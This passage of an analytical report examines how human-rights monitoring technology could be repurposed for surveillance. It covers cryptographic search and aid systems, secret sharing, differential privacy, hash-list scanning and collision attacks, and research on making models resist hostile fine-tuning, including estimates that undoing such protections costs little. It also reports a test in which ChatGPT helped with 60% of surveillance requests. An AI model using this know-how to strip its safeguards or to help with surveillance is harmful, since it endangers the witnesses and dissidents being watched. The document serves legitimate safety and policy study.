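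After a match, the two journalists can discuss anonymously whether to share the document. An outsider who noticed the conversation could guess that the search had succeeded, so every journalist's computer sends dummy messages to all the others at random times, and a real message replaces a dummy.

ICIJ's members mostly feared companies, governments and organised crime. The search system's designers also considered the threat from journalists who had been bribed or hacked. They designed the system so that ICIJ couldn't read searches or link them to a journalist, which leaves little reason to coerce ICIJ. Members still have to trust ICIJ to keep the server running and to admit only real journalists. Each month, ICIJ gives every member a limited number of single-use search tokens, signed so that ICIJ can't recognise them later.

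The random number c hides the searched names from document owners. A proof shows that a searcher learns nothing about the owners' documents beyond the matches, but it treats the scrambling function as perfectly random and assumes that a variant of the Diffie-Hellman problem is hard, which nobody has proved. This assumption requires at least that nobody can work out s from x and xˢ. A dishonest member who found a way to do so would need only one reply, and could then test as many names as she liked without using another token. The system relies on Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to hide who is searching, but Tor fails against someone who can watch the whole network.

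The system needs little computing time or bandwidth. With 1,000 journalists who each share 1,000 documents containing 100 names, publishing a list takes 14 seconds and produces a 400-kilobyte file. Processing the replies from all 999 colleagues takes about 27 seconds and one megabyte of data. Dummy messages would use another 16.5 megabytes a day if each journalist sent four a day to every colleague, and a real message would then wait six hours on average. The team built and timed only the search and token software, so the messaging figures are estimates.

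Anyone allowed to search can still learn from the answers. Each query covers up to ten names, so testing 10,000 names takes 1,000 queries. Every owner answers every query, so these would cover all the archives. At 50 tokens a month, one per query, a corrupt member would need 20 months, but ten working together would need two. A secret policeman inside the network may need only one query to find out whether anyone holds a document that names a particular woman. Owners can't refuse to answer him, because the system hides his search as it does every other member's.

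A network of rights groups could reduce this danger by leaving witnesses' names out of the index and listing only commanders, army units and places. The groups would no longer discover when two of them were interviewing the same witness, but that seems a reasonable trade-off.

### Aid without a record of who collected it

Aid agencies have to stop people collecting aid twice and show donors where the goods went. Many use a central database to do this, sometimes with fingerprints, as in the joint registration of Rohingya refugees. *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative, developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross, that keeps the information on a smart card or phone the recipient carries.

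A registration desk first checks that a household is eligible, for example by asking village elders, and loads its entitlement onto a card. The household's cards share a secret number k. When someone comes to collect, the card shows the distribution desk the entitlement and a tag:

tag = F(k, month)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without k. If a relative brings the household's second card in the same month, the card produces the same tag and staff at the desk turn him away. The next month's tag looks unrelated, so staff can't use it to recognise the household.

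The card also seals the entitlement m inside a number called a commitment, gᵐhʳ. Here g and h are public, and r is a random number that hides m. Suppose three households are entitled to 5, 3 and 8 bags of rice. Multiplying their commitments adds the amounts:

g⁵hᵃ × g³hᵇ × g⁸hᶜ = g¹⁶hᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ

The distribution desk gives an auditor the commitments, the total of 16 bags and the sum a + b + c. The auditor can confirm that the total is right and that valid cards signed the commitments, without learning what any one household received. If 20 bags have left the warehouse, the desk has to explain the other four.

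The table sets out what each party learns in the two systems when the assumptions hold.

| System | Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatashareNetwork | Searcher | Which of an owner's numbered documents contain the names searched for | The other names in them, or who the owner is |
| DatashareNetwork | Document owner | That a member has made a search | The names searched for, or who searched |
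| DatashareNetwork | ICIJ | Who requests tokens | What anyone searches for or discusses |
| Red Cross system | Registration desk | Household details and entitlement | Who collects aid, and when |
| Red Cross system | Distribution desk | The entitlement and a one-month tag | The household's name or past visits |
| Red Cross system | Auditor | Total goods and number of households | What any household received |

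The threat model assumes that recipients may cheat and that distribution desks and auditors may spy on them. The registration desk has to be honest, because it sees each household's details and could register invented families. The card version also relies on a chip that nobody can open, because every card contains the same signing key and anyone who extracted it could forge claims. The phone version has no shared key, and each phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

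Collecting aid with a card takes less than five seconds when 512 households are on the list of cancelled cards. The card spends 3.3 seconds of that processing the list, and this time grows in proportion to the list's length. The Red Cross sometimes serves more than 300,000 households a year. If it cancelled the cards of 2% of them, each collection would take about 40 seconds, which could mean dangerously long queues in a war zone.

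The privacy proof compares only households with the same entitlement. If a single family in a camp receives 11 bags, staff can recognise it every month by that number. The proof also excludes pairs in which only one household is on the cancelled list. An army that captured both the registration records and the distribution desk could probably exploit this by testing a card against a series of doctored lists until its refusals revealed the owner. Cryptography also cannot prevent a gunman from taking a family's rice after they have collected it.

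Even so, this is a big improvement on a central database. The agency never builds a record of who collected what and when, and if it needs fingerprints, it can store them on the cards alone. With such a system, UNHCR would have had no central set of Rohingya fingerprints for Bangladesh to pass to Myanmar. But Bangladesh wanted the data for repatriation, so it might have rejected the design.

The 2023 system handles only fixed rations. Luvison, Chatel and colleagues designed a card that lets people spend a set budget at different vendors, and proved similar privacy properties for it (*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution*, 2024).

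### Splitting the key

Some records, including the registration list and witnesses' statements, have to be kept. A custodian can encrypt them, but anyone who can compel the key holder can still read them. Threshold secret sharing divides the key into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

The usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes the key as the value of a curve at x = 0. Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 12, and custodians 2 to 5 receive 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine the curve, so custodians 1, 2 and 3 can calculate f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two of the points. Real systems use remainders after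 division by a large prime number, so two shares leave every possible key equally likely.

Suppose each of five custodians has a 20% chance of being forced to give up its share, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

With a single key-holder it would be 20%. Requiring more custodians makes forced disclosure less likely but losing the key more likely. The next table assumes that each custodian also has a 20% chance of losing its share.

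| Custodians needed, out of five | Chance of forced disclosure | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |

In the earlier example based on the Yale lab's records, keeping three full copies gave a 14% chance of at least one leak. Suppose five custodians with the same individual risks each hold an encrypted copy and one share of the key, and any three shares can open the records. The chance that enough shares leak to open the records is then about 0.1%, but the chance of losing access rises from 0.8% to 5.8%.

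This protection depends on the custodians being independent. If at least three of the five answer to one court, and that court has a 20% chance of ordering disclosure, the risk returns to about 20%. With two custodians in one country, two in another and one in a third, and a 20% chance that each country compels everyone in it, the risk is 10.4%. An organisation choosing custodians should therefore consider who can put pressure on them before considering how many there are. A custodian with legal immunity also helps, because it is less likely to be compelled.

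A key split among custodians protects an archive only while the archive is encrypted. Investigators have to decrypt a statement to read it, and while it is decrypted, a raid on their office can capture the text. They can limit the loss by giving each case its own key and asking the custodians to release one key at a time.

### Hiding a person in a statistic

A monitor may want to publish figures without exposing the people counted in them. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of how well a statistic hides one person. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular woman. For every set of possible published results, the following must hold, and must still hold with the two datasets swapped:

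P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, so the publisher can meet the definition by adding a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has this density:

(ε / 2) × e^(−ε|z|)

The average size of this noise is 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by two on average and within six of the true count 95% of the time. The two probabilities in the definition then differ by a factor of at most 1.65. If the police thought there was an even chance that the woman was in a camp, the published count could raise their estimate to at most 62%, even if they knew about everyone else there.

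But this gives almost no protection to a large group. Suppose 3,000 displaced people shelter in one valley and the three valleys around it are empty. A monitor using ε = 0.5 might publish counts of 2, −1, 3,004 and 1. Nobody can tell from these whether a given woman is in the camp, but a commander can see which valley to attack. To hide the whole group as well as it hides one person, the monitor would need to add 3,000 times as much noise, which would change each count by about 6,000 people on average. That would also prevent an aid agency from using the figures to decide where to send food.

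Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because the values of ε add up for anyone who appears in every count. After 35 weekly counts, the period in the Umati example, the factor of 1.65 could grow to about 40 million. A monitor can prevent this by adding more noise to each count or publishing fewer counts. Differential privacy would have made Umati's hypothetical table of 6,720 cells useless, because the typical error of two would have exceeded the average of less than one statement per cell. Umati's staff would have had to publish broader categories, which would have been wise even without differential privacy.

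### Who writes the list

Mathematical limits on what a program reveals don't determine what it searches for. This became the main point of dispute in August 2021, when Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos backed up to iCloud. The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short fingerprint designed to stay the same when the photo is resized. A cryptographic protocol would compare the hashes with a list, and Apple would see nothing until an account had at least 30 matches. Apple published the protocol with an analysis of its security. According to Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)*, the phone would learn only the number of matches needed for a report and the length of the list.

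Two months later, 14 security experts published their objections in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). One of them, Carmela Troncoso, had helped to design DatashareNetwork and later worked on the Red Cross system. The paper argues that even a matcher that reports only listed items can become a tool of mass surveillance, because a government can order additions to the list, and criminals or foreign spies can bribe or hack the people who maintain it. Similarly, *Outside Looking In* (2022) warns that someone with access to a matching server could add hashes of chosen images and find out who had sent them.

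Abelson and colleagues cite one earlier system that hid its targets, Green Dam, which China required sellers to install on all new PCs in 2009. It was presented as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. This shows that a scanner can have a secret second purpose. However, Green Dam seems to have had that purpose from the start, so it isn't evidence that a list limited to its stated purpose will later be expanded.

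A rights group that searches videos for wanted commanders would face the same problem. A proof that its software reports only listed faces would still hold if someone added a witness to the list.

The most direct answer is to publish the list. Apple couldn't do this, because possessing the images is a crime in many countries, and a list of hashes alone doesn't show what the pictures are. Abelson and colleagues conclude that the secrecy such systems need is incompatible with accountability. Their argument is weaker for rights monitors, who could publish the names and photographs of commanders a court has already indicted. It still applies to suspects who don't yet know they are under investigation.

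Another answer is to require several approvers. Apple planned to scan for an image only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Critics replied that Apple might drop the rule under government pressure, and that two allied states, such as Russia and Belarus, could agree on which images to supply. An attacker could also fool honest approvers by altering an abuse image until its hash matched that of another image, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. Both organisations would see an abuse image and approve it, and the scanner would then flag the protest photo. Within 48 hours of code for Apple's hash function being published, people had created different images with matching hashes. Apple also planned a second, secret hash and a check by its own staff, which would probably catch this trick unless a government influenced the staff too.

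Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed protocols that let the public check more of this. Outside groups can certify that they approved the list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image isn't on it, and users eventually learn of false matches. These protocols would make it harder to secretly add a famous protest photo, but they would do less for a witness, who can't ask about a photo of herself that she doesn't know the police have. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software.

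Tamper-evident audit logs can record each addition and who approved it. A log helps afterwards if an independent reader can see what was added and has the power to remove it, but the scanner may already have reported someone by then.

These replies make abuse harder, but somebody must still choose the approvers and respond to what the log shows. Apple abandoned the system before launching it, so nobody knows whether governments would have taken over its list. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), the company said in August 2023 that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Britain's online safety legislation of the same year still included a provision for scanning encrypted messages for child-abuse content.

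### Which routes the methods close

Cryptography and data minimisation work best against one of the five routes to repurposing, in which a custodian's records are shared, seized or leaked. They prevent this completely only for information that nobody collected. For everything else, the protection depends on who holds the keys, who is allowed to search, and whether a file is open when a raid comes.

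These guarantees only partly protect against a change of funder or mandate. A new funder can't open the old archive if most of the key-holders are outside its control. It also can't lock investigators out, as the State Department did to the Yale lab, if they keep a copy and can reach enough of the key-holders to open it. But the funder can still order staff to start collecting names or to search for different people.

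These methods do very little to stop a supplier from providing tools to a state, or to stop others from copying them. The code for DatashareNetwork and the Red Cross system is public, so a ministry could copy the aid software and make it record every visitor's name. Encryption can even make it harder for a supplier to notice misuse.

These guarantees also cannot stop a hostile party from reading published findings. Adding noise to a table can hide one person, and delaying publication can help people who have time to move. But once a monitor publishes an accurate map of a camp that is still there, an attacker can use it without breaking any encryption.

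## Controlled experiments on models restricted to one task

Encryption cannot stop people from repurposing a tool that its developer has given away, so any protection must be in the model itself. The model would need to be good at monitoring and hard to adapt to surveillance. The simplest candidate is a model that recognises only one kind of object.

### Detectors for banned munitions

VFRAME, a project founded by the artist Adam Harvey, makes software that finds particular weapons in videos from war zones. In 2022 it searched the Syrian Archive, a collection of more than 3 million videos, for the RBK-250, a bomb that scatters bomblets. It found the bomb in over 1,000 videos, according to Ars Electronica. The archive holds about 10 billion frames, which would take one person working full time more than 50 years to watch at 25 frames a second.

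The main obstacle to building such a detector is a shortage of training pictures. Harvey and LeBrun (2023), in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, describe how they overcame this for the 9N235, a bomblet widely documented in Ukraine, and the nearly identical 9N210. They took about 200 photographs of a real bomblet, with its explosive removed, at a military bomb-disposal centre. From these they built a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre, then used it to render more than 10,000 training pictures with different lighting, dirt and damage. Software labelled each picture.

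A detector trained and tested only on rendered pictures scores misleadingly well, so the team also 3D-printed replicas, covered them in mud and photographed them outdoors. Harvey had already done this for a bomblet used in Syria. In the Onassis Foundation's *3D Printed Training Data* (2022), he describes working out its shape from military guides and videos, then photographing the painted replica thousands of times in staged Syrian landscapes, so nobody had to handle a live munition.

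In tests, the Ukraine detector found 2,076 of 2,099 bomblets and raised 63 false alarms. Only 44 of the 2,099 examples came from social media, where investigators would use the detector. The rest showed replicas or munitions with no explosive. Harvey and LeBrun warn that outsiders can't check the score because the test pictures aren't public. False alarms also add up in a large archive, as they do in speech monitoring. A detector that wrongly flagged one frame in 100,000 would produce 100,000 false flags in the Syrian Archive.

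This software looks for bomblets and ignores people, which makes it about as harmless as monitoring software gets. But each video it flags has an uploader and a date, and often shows a recognisable street. An army could run an unmodified copy on public videos to learn which of its cluster-bomb attacks people had filmed, and who had posted the evidence. Harvey and LeBrun recognise a related danger in their test data, because pictures collected in the field could reveal sensitive locations. The next version, for drones, could be riskier if it mapped unexploded bomblets, which would help deminers but also anyone who wanted to collect the explosives.

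Retraining the software would be easy. VFRAME built the detector on YOLOv5, a later program in the family whose military uses had worried Redmon and Farhadi. Ultralytics' *Train YOLOv5 on Custom Data* explains that a user collects pictures, marks the objects in them and runs a training program, and that other AI models can do much of the marking. VFRAME has also used the same framework to find faces. Adam Harvey Studio's *DFACE* describes a web app that detects up to 1,000 faces in a photo, some only 10 pixels across, so that activists can blur them before posting. The photos never leave the user's device. Someone could adapt the code to find faces without blurring them.

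But someone who wanted to find people would gain nothing by starting from VFRAME's munition detector. The standard version of YOLOv5 already recognises people, and "person" is the first category in Ultralytics' example. In the earlier formula, C₁ equals C₀. The detector is fairly safe to publish mainly because better starting points for surveillance are freely available. Its narrow purpose contributes little to that safety. The same reasoning does not apply to a model that does something rare.

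### Making a model resist retraining

Developers of rarer models could try to make them poor starting points for a forbidden task. In an early attempt, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers by rewarding accuracy on an authorised kind of picture and errors on an unauthorised kind. They mostly wanted to protect companies' property, but a rights group might use the method to build a roof finder that works on satellite images and fails on drone footage. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, reviewed later work and pointed out that researchers had often overlooked whether such restrictions survive attempts to remove them.

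Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, made resistance to retraining the goal. One of the misuses they had in mind was a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents. They wanted a published model to give an attacker no head start on the blocked task, which they measured like this:

head start = A(published model, n) − A(blank model, n)

Here A is the best performance an attacker can reach on the blocked task by fine-tuning with n labelled examples, and a blank model has random weights. If the head start is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing by starting from the restricted model instead of a blank one.

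To achieve this, the training program rehearses the attack. In each round it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the blocked task for K steps and records the copy's error after each step. It then adjusts the original model to reduce this quantity:

loss = W − (B₁ + B₂ + … + B_K) / K

The loss is W minus the average of B₁ to B_K, where W is the model's error on the wanted task and B₁ to B_K are the copy's errors on the blocked task as the rehearsed attack proceeds. Subtracting that average steers training towards models on which the attack goes badly. Suppose two versions of a model both have W = 0.30. On the first, the attack steadily reduces the error, which averages 0.40, so the loss is −0.10. On the second, the error stays at 0.69, the level expected from coin-flipping, so the loss is lower, at −0.39. The program also tunes the rehearsed attacker's settings, so the attacker improves over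 time. A further correction stops the model from learning to give the wrong answer every time, which a real attacker could reverse.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. They wanted the model to identify occupations but resist being fine-tuned to identify gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of training, they gave a simulated attacker 50 attempts to find the best fine-tuning settings, and repeated the search six times with different examples.

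The protected model predicted gender about as well as an untrained one, however many examples the attacker had. An older method that doesn't rehearse the attack gave no visible protection. Rehearsing only 16 steps of the attack was enough, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000. The protected model also learned to predict occupations from a few examples better than an ordinary BERT-tiny, but its training had already included occupations, which gave it an advantage.

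Retraining the protected model took about as much data as starting from scratch, which counts against the strongest version of the view that algorithms aren't tied to a purpose. But even a blank model can learn to identify gender given enough examples, so the protection slows an attacker down without making the task impossible. An attacker could also download an ordinary copy of BERT-tiny, which has the head start that the protected version lacks. The method is therefore useful only for a model with no unprotected equivalent.

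It would also be awkward for a rights group to use, because the developer has to know the forbidden task in advance and collect data for it. A group that wanted to stop its incitement classifier from learning to find dissidents would need a labelled set of dissidents' posts, which a government would want to seize. The wanted and forbidden tasks may also overlap. If most of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, identifying the nurses also provides information about gender. Similarly, a model that can tell which ethnic group a speaker is threatening has learned much about how people refer to that group.

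*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. Its method ties harmful and useful abilities together, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the whole model. The protection worked against a range of attacks, including some tailored to it. Attacks that optimise for a harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities are left for future research.

### Keeping knowledge out of published models

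Most recent research on protecting open-weight models concerns weapons knowledge, or a harmless stand-in such as medicine, rather than surveillance. Developers usually add protections after the main training, and these weaken quickly under further training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for removing knowledge from a finished model resist only several hundred steps (updates to the weights) of hostile fine-tuning.

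Filtering the training data works better, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand. The filtering did no apparent harm to unrelated abilities.

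The filtering is much less impressive when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed would cost less than $100. They also ran their own test on models that predict the properties of proteins, with viruses left out of the training data. Fine-tuning the largest model to restore what it had lost cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much bigger ones.

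These prices cover only computing and assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real bottleneck for biological weapons, because their biology material came from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. A security service would rarely lack data for surveillance, since police forces already hold labelled photographs of faces and public posts are cheap to collect.

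Several newer methods go further than filtering out whole documents:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine. On medical text, their largest models performed as if they had had about one 7,000th of the computing power for training.
- Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a way to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of a model so that the developer can remove it. Restoring the biology knowledge they removed took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method applied to a finished model.
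- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with a billion parameters. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

The three figures measure different things against different baselines, so they don't show which method is best. Even the last may not be enough, because twenty times a computing bill of under $100 is still under $2,000. That is little money for a police force, though it might deter a hobbyist.

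There is also good reason to doubt that filtering would prevent surveillance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Surveillance relies mostly on ordinary skills such as reading names, comparing faces and summarising posts. A model learns these from nearly all its training data, and a rights monitor needs them too.

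Filtered models can also use the missing information if it is in the prompt. Finding that information may be the hard part for someone trying to make a weapon, but someone running a surveillance system usually already has it, as a photograph or a file of messages, and only wants it sorted. For example, a model trained on no text about Kenyan activists could still sort their emails.

Geolocation may be an exception, because a program locates photos more accurately when it was trained on pictures of the same area. A developer could leave all pictures of a besieged region out of the training data, which would make it harder for an army to locate the people filming there. But this would hinder investigators just as much when they try to verify the same videos.

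Few developers measure how well their protections hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls such tests necessary and finds that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the range of changes users can make to a published model.

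### Refusing requests on a hosted service

A developer that offers only hosted access can train its model to refuse harmful requests, and outsiders can't freely retrain it to comply. Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent tested how often ChatGPT refuses to help with surveillance. They wrote 55 requests in plain language, based on known surveillance systems and earlier research on AI risks, and entered each one on the public website in a new session without logging in. They judged that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the requests, or 60%.

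ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only two of the seven about automated systems that would monitor people and act on the results with little human review. One likely reason is that a request to plan a camera network looks like ordinary engineering. ChatGPT mentioned laws, policies or ethics in 44% of its answers.

The 60% figure applies only to these 55 requests and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT complies in general. Hussain and Vincent didn't try to make the requests representative, and they tested one product in spring 2026 without knowing which version of the model was answering. One person scored all the answers as either helpful or not. The researchers didn't compare the answers with what a web search would have found, so the study doesn't show how much ChatGPT adds. They suspect it adds most for people with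 little technical skill, because it gathers scattered information and answers follow-up questions.

A higher refusal rate wouldn't necessarily be better for human rights. Hussain and Vincent point out that journalists, police and stalkers can all use the same techniques to profile someone from public sources, and that people have defended face recognition as a way to identify dead soldiers and document war crimes. An investigator looking for a commander and a security officer looking for a witness may both upload a photograph and ask where else the person appears. Users could be required to give a reason, but the officer can claim to be an investigator.

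Suppose 900 investigators and 100 security service officers make this request in the same words. If the model refuses 80% of the time, it helps 180 investigators and 20 officers. Changing the refusal rate would change both numbers in the same proportion, because the model can't distinguish the two groups from the request.

Checking users' identities could separate the investigators from the officers. If the service approved 90% of the investigators and 5% of the officers, it would help 810 investigators and 5 officers. It could let everyone search for weapons and vehicles, but let only approved groups search for faces. Developers have some technical ways to do this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is serving trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues note that confining an ability to one part of a model can produce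 two versions from a single training run, with the full version reserved for trusted users.

In practice, the error rates might be much worse than in this example. A police force can easily prove that it is an official body, while a group secretly documenting that force may have no legal existence. An account also stays approved when someone seizes a laptop that is logged in to it. And the service would hold a register of human-rights investigators, which a court could demand or a hacker could steal.

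Tokens like ICIJ's might partly solve that last problem, since a service could check a group once and then accept its requests without knowing which group sent them. But this would also make it harder for the service to trace misuse to a particular group and cut that group off.

### Testing a rights-monitoring model

None of these experiments involved converting a protected rights-monitoring model to surveillance. Maiwald and colleagues' method would be a good basis for such an experiment. They fine-tuned each filtered model until it matched an unfiltered one, checked its progress every 500 steps, and converted the computing used into dollars. A similar experiment could measure the dollar cost of turning a monitoring model into a surveillance tool with a set level of accuracy.

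Testing a speech-monitoring model for a language such as Luganda would be more informative than testing a munition detector, because an attacker would have fewer free alternatives to the model. The forbidden task should resemble surveillance without creating a usable tool. For example, actors could play supporters of two invented parties in recorded talk-show calls, and the attackers would try to make the model sort the callers by party. One team of attackers would have the resources of a state and another those of a small militia, and neither would include the model's developers.

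The teams would need to price several starting points, because what matters is how much the release saves an attacker:

saving = cost of the cheapest alternative − cost of converting the released model

If the result is negative, the saving is zero because the attacker will use the alternative. The table shows three possible results with invented figures.

| Forbidden task | Cheapest alternative | Converting the unprotected model | Converting the protected model | Saving from the protected model |
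|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people in photographs | $50 | $200 | $4,000 | None |
| Sorting Luganda callers by party | $20,000 | $500 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| The same task, with stronger protection | $20,000 | $500 | $25,000 | None |

In the first row, protection makes conversion 20 times as expensive but achieves nothing, because the attacker never wanted the model. In the second, it makes conversion eight times as expensive but removes less than a fifth of the $19,500 that the unprotected model would have saved the attacker. Reporting only how many times the cost rose would make both results look like successes.

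The experiment should separately record the data, computing and staff time needed to retrain the model for surveillance. A police force with years of recordings may need to pay only for computing, while a militia may have neither recordings nor anyone who can run the training. The experiment should also measure how well the protected model still performs its monitoring task in each language or region, since an average could hide a large loss in one.

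The cheapest successful attack found in testing would give only an upper limit on the cost of repurposing the model. A developer would have to repeat the test before each release as free models and training methods improved.

The teams should also try to misuse the model without changing it, which would probably be the more important test for a detector like VFRAME's. They could run it on staged videos posted by volunteers and count how many of the people filming they could identify.
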